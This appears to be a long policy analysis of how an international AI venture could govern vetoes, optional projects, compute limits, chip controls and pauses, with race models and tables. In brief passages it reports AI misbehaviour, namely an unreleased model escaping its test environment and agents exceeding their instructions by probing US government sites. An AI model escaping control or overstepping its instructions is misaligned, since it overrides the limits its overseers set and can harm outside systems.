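Spaceflight endangers outsiders too, so a 1972 international convention makes a country that launches a space object liable for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada billed the Soviet Union for the clean-up and in 1981 received 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what it had asked for.

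The same rule would be useful for small AI accidents. Participants who knew they had to cover everybody's losses would have a reason to consider them when making decisions. In the example above, the five would not publish the weights, because they would expect €640 million in claims from the other four, which is more than they stand to gain.

But compensation would not work for the most serious accidents. If the attacks happened, the five would owe the others €32 billion for a release that had brought them €1 billion, and they might refuse to pay. No payment could make up for a pandemic. Canada could prove whose satellite it was, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

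### A test for optional projects

A reasonable test is whether an accident, theft or misuse in a project could seriously harm a member that takes no part in it. If it could, every member should vote on whether the project is safe enough, including those that won't pay for it.

| Project | What could happen to a member that stays out | Who should vote on going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A scan reader offered as a controlled service | Its own companies lose some sales | Participants |
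| Adapting an approved model to another language | Very little | Participants |
| A model that designs drugs | Someone uses it to design a poison | All members |
| A training run larger than any before | Someone steals the weights, or the model escapes | All members |
| Publishing the weights of a powerful model | Criminals use a copy against it | All members |

A project's purpose is a poor guide to the answer. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-discovery software had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours after they set it to search for toxicity. A medical model could therefore fail the test because of its other capabilities.

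The test leaves out commercial losses. If it counted them, a member with a struggling AI company could claim a vote on nearly everything, and the vetoes that opting out was supposed to remove would return. It is harder to decide whether the test should cover military uses. A model that strengthens five countries' armed forces may threaten the sixth even if it works as intended. ESA's Convention limits the agency to peaceful purposes, which prevents most such disputes there. An AI venture could make the same promise, but compliance would be harder to verify because a model that writes software for a hospital can also write software for an army.

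The safety board is better placed to apply the test than the participants, who would be tempted to call every project harmless. All members should vote on a project until the board has cleared it as optional, and the board should review that decision at each new phase.

The full membership could vote on some decisions without giving non-payers control over everything. The participants could still choose the model's features, budget and timetable by themselves. The other members would vote only on starting the training run, enlarging it and releasing the model.

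Countries outside the venture face the same cyberattacks as the four members in the example, but no voting rule among the nine governments gives them a say.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Europe has started something close to an optional programme for AI. Seven of the 27 EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities.

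EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on the AI chips in their public computing centres, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training (newer chips would do more), a year's allowance would come to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. This is seven times the earlier estimate for GPT-4, but only a seventh of the size at which Forethought's treaty would require the venture's permission.

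At ESA, the Declaration fixes each participant's share. EFAI's founders announced the lab before settling each state's exact commitment, which is still open, according to Paperjam's *IA*. A state could therefore still make the kind of late refusal that ended the asteroid mission, although private money makes EFAI less dependent on any one government.

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022. The Commission has promised to approve it quickly. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes new initiative to support European cultural and linguistic diversity* (2025) describes an existing EDIC that deals with the shortage of European language data for training AI models. At least three member states are needed to set up an EDIC, and only states that contribute can vote. Others may observe, or join later on fair terms. The Commission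 has no vote, but it can veto decisions about work funded by EU programmes it manages itself. Its power to block EFAI's decisions would therefore depend on how much of the lab's work those programmes fund.

EFAI's founders do not appear to have published draft statutes, voting rules or a policy on releasing models, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether votes will depend on financial contributions, whether a single founder will be able to stop a project, or who will decide if a model is too dangerous to publish. The launch announcement promises "open science", which could mean publishing papers, code or model weights.

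The difference matters to the 20 countries that have not joined. If EFAI publishes only its papers and code, most of its projects would probably pass the test above. If it later publishes the weights of a powerful model, those countries would share the risk, and under the rules for EDICs they could at most observe the vote. But a contribution doesn't have to be in money, so any of them could lend EFAI some computing time or a few researchers and ask for a vote in return. It would do better to ask before the founders settle the statutes.

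## Vetoes while other AI programmes continue outside

A member's veto can stop a training run inside the venture, but it doesn't bind outside programmes. If one of them trains a similar model six months later, the veto has delayed the danger by six months, and the model belongs to a programme in which the members have no vote. A veto's effect therefore depends on how far ahead the venture is and how easily someone else can take up the blocked work.

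### How much delay a lead can absorb

Suppose the venture leads the best outside programme by L months, both advance at the same pace, and each dispute halts the venture's work for d months. After k disputes, the lead is L − kd. With a nine-month lead and two-month halts, the venture is still a month ahead after four disputes, but after five it is a month behind and its vetoes no longer apply to the most capable models.

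A veto can delay the blocked work worldwide only until someone else does it. That could be a programme outside the venture, or a member that is free to train large models at home and has learned the methods inside the venture.

| Who else could do the blocked run | World's delay from a one-month dispute | World's delay from a nine-month dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 month | 9 months |
| An outside programme six months behind | 1 month | 6 months |
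| A member that can start the run at home within two months | 1 month | 2 months |

Short halts to fix a particular problem remain fully effective in all three cases, but long vetoes lose most of their effect if members may run their own programmes.

Outside programmes may also be slower or faster than the venture. If the venture starts L months ahead and the best outside programme moves at r times the venture's pace, the venture's lead after T months, D of them lost to disputes, is L + (1 − r)T − D months of its own work.

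| Lead at the start | Pace of the best outside programme | Total delay that uses up the lead over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half the venture's | 18 months |
| 6 months | The same | 6 months |
| 6 months | 20 percent faster | About 1 month |
| 12 months | 20 percent faster | About 7 months |

A rival's pace depends partly on how many chips it has. If progress were proportional to computing power, a rival with half as many chips as the venture would move at half its pace. If progress grew only with the square root of computing power, the same rival would move at 71 percent of the venture's pace, and it would catch up with a venture that had a six-month lead after 13 months of delay instead of 18. The largest rival's computing power matters more than the total outside the venture, since ten small programmes that keep their results secret are slower than one with all their chips.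 Engineers who are tired of waiting for a vote may also leave for outside programmes, which slows the venture and speeds up its rivals.

A large advantage in chips doesn't guarantee a long lead in AI. Chinese models remain close to the best American ones, even though Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, says they keep up through smuggled chips, computing in foreign data centres, and distillation, in which a laboratory collects a rival model's answers through thousands of fake accounts to copy its abilities.

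If distillation works that well, vetoing a training run shortens the venture's lead, but vetoing a release may lengthen it because outsiders then have no answers from the model to copy.

Leads also shrink when everyone speeds up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the same feedback starting across the industry. A rival that doubled its pace could do six months' work in three. A venture that paused would also lose the help its next model could have given its researchers, so a month's halt might set it back by more than a month.

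### A race in which safety costs speed

The lead-and-delay model assumes that outside programmes do not react to the venture. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that respond to each other by taking fewer safety precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

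Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

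| | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

An AI race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. This supports merging national programmes into a venture and, as Forethought proposes, giving well-behaved outsiders a share of the profits, since they would then lose less if the venture won.

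Inspectors who report how close a rival is could lead both sides to take more risks. A venture could instead ask them to report only whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and winning.

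Suppose the leader has a safety board that sets its safety level and won't back down. If the board insists on 0.8, the only rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the risk rises to about 50 percent. If the board insists on 1, the rival can win at just under 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30 percent. Insisting on 0.8 does worst here because the leader gives up the win, but the rival still has to keep its safety level low to beat it. Insisting on 1 does well only because there is one rival. Two rivals of similar ability would undercut each other on safety.

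A real vote shouldn't be based on these numbers, because the model has one winner and no second chances, and it leaves out enforceable agreements between the teams. But it shows that a safety board can't judge the effect of its veto without considering how rivals will react.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the evaluators don't limit how fast it trains. Amodei also noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support. A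 venture founded by treaty could provide a legal basis for such coordination.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In early September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training again because its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar".

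OpenAI says the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said it came "at a real competitive cost". Eleven days would use up only about a third of a one-month lead. The episode therefore shows that a company can stop on its own, but it gives little indication of how far a six-month veto would set a venture back.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. It also doesn't specify who would give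 a laboratory permission to pass a limit.

Governments have made similar appeals, but mostly without the most important countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission signed the September call, which also asked for mandatory testing before release. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Three of these six are among the nine founders in Forethought's proposal. By mid-October, more than 30 countries had signed.

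The signatories of the November declaration in Paris included France, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments and Google did not sign that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. If governments agreed on a shared limit, common tests would make it easier to verify.

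In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, according to Condon. Trump then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. On the lead-and-delay model, however, a long lead is what makes it possible to slow down. After the two met again in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

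### Making a veto reach further

A veto over training is stronger if members also promise not to train elsewhere. Forethought includes such a promise by limiting members' own training runs to 10^27 FLOP, and outsiders must also respect this limit to stay in good standing. If the venture lets a member exceed the limit, that member must accept checks that it isn't training its model to meaningfully automate AI research. This condition is well chosen because automated research could let a small programme catch up quickly.

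At the rate assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, reaching 10^27 FLOP in three months would take about 320,000 chips, a number that would be hard to hide. But the limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing needed halved each year, a run just below the limit in 2029 could match one eight times as large in 2026. Forethought would let the venture adjust the limit, apparently by simple majority, so the United States could raise it alone and let its companies do what the other members had blocked.

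The promise also needs to be backed by something, most obviously access to chips. Forethought's draft lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership and would cut countries that break the rules out of AI-related trade. Belfield proposes that only states with certified regulation should be able to import the best chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each nuclear product on the international export control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

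That concentration helps only if the right countries take part. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. The venture might therefore depend on a non-founder to enforce its most important rule. Export bans also don't remove chips already sold, and they give excluded countries a reason to develop their own.

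Inspectors would have to confirm that members and outsiders kept their promises. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Chip licences could eventually enforce a limit directly. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile bases.

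Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues for connecting many national testing institutes rather than creating a single world body. The internet's security teams work this way, sharing methods and warnings across borders. A network would be well suited to detecting violations because a country could not silence it by capturing one office. But if the institutes disagreed about whether a training run had exceeded the limit, someone would still have to decide whether to cut off the chips.

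All this would move the venture towards a monopoly. Forethought wants it to have one for at least a short time. Altman and Brockman, whose company would lose its independence as a developer, write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It is therefore more important in an exclusive venture than in one with competitors that some votes can't be won by the United States alone.

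### Threats to leave

A member that can't get its way inside the venture may threaten to leave and build the model alone. Suppose country A expects to gain €10 billion from a training run that the venture has blocked. Finishing the run alone would cost A an extra €4 billion, and leaving would cost it €3 billion in lost staff, chips and profits. A would still gain €3 billion by leaving, so the other members have to take its threat seriously. Country B wants the same run but would have to spend an extra €20 billion to finish it alone, so the other members wouldn't believe a threat from B to leave.

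The two countries may have identical vetoes in the statutes, but only A's is fully effective, because A can do a blocked run at home and B has nowhere else to do one. In Forethought's venture, A would be the United States, which would host half the venture's computing power and is home to the strongest AI companies.

Smaller members can reduce this advantage by acting together. Forethought lists threats they could make to bring the United States into a venture, such as withholding chips or chipmaking machines, closing their markets, or building a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". The same threats could discourage the United States from leaving. In the example, the chip-producing members would have to raise A's cost of leaving from €3 billion to more than €6 billion. One country probably couldn't do that alone, and any country that tried would lose sales.

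If member A credibly threatens to leave and do a training run outside the venture, the other members should compare the run inside the venture with the same run outside, not with no run. Suppose the risk of a serious accident is 3 percent under the venture's inspectors and 8 percent without them. If A would leave, blocking the run makes the world less safe. The others would do better to offer their consent in return for stronger monitoring, since their veto may still be enough to improve the run even though it can't prevent it.

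A treaty can also make leaving slower. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. An AI venture could let governments stop paying after three months, as Intelsat did, but hold them to the training limit for two years after they leave. A departing government might ignore the limit, but the others would have agreed in advance to count this as a breach and could stop its chip deliveries.

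These rules matter more as the venture gets older. A country that leaves before the first training run takes little with it, but after five runs it takes engineers who know how to train the best models. Making departure very expensive from the start would deter countries from joining and trap small members in a venture that the United States might come to dominate. Small members need to be able to withdraw their money, even if they can't immediately start a large run of their own.

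### What the leader's pause still buys

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Forethought says that even pausing for a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for extending the American lead over China, to gain time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. But a lead gives safety researchers more time only if the leader is willing to slow down.

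Whether a pause longer than the venture's lead can help depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the venture's next model has a 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, and each month of safety work lowers that risk by one percentage point. A rival is six months behind, moves at the same pace, and will run a 15 percent risk when it reaches the same stage.

| Length of the venture's pause | Risk if only the first model can cause a disaster | Risk if either model can |
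|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23.5% |
| Five months | 5% | 19.3% |
| Nine months | 15% | 15.9% |

If the first model would give its owner the power to stop everyone else, as in the race model, the venture should never pause for longer than its lead. If any capable model could escape or help an attacker, a longer pause still removes one source of danger, even though the rival continues. The break-in at Hugging Face was this kind of accident, and Amodei says similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry.

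Publishing the safety work would help in both cases. If the rival adopted all six months of work, its risk would fall to 9 percent, so even a pause that lost the lead would be slightly safer than no pause. If the rival adopted half, its risk would be 12 percent, and a pause that lost the lead would still be a mistake if only the first model mattered.

A leader can also set an example. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general direction. This is evidence that other developers can follow a step one takes alone, but admitting evaluators delays a developer much less than stopping a run. In an essay written between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

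Rivals may also distrust a leader who asks everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A venture would face the same suspicion, because an equal slowdown would keep it in front.

A venture with a nine-month lead could stop scaling for one month before its rivals do, then extend the pause a month at a time for as long as its main rivals also stopped and let inspectors confirm it. If they refused, the venture would have lost a ninth of its lead. This kind of pause should end by default if the rivals carry on, but a halt prompted by a warning about a particular model should not end for that reason, since a rival's decision to keep training doesn't make that model any safer.
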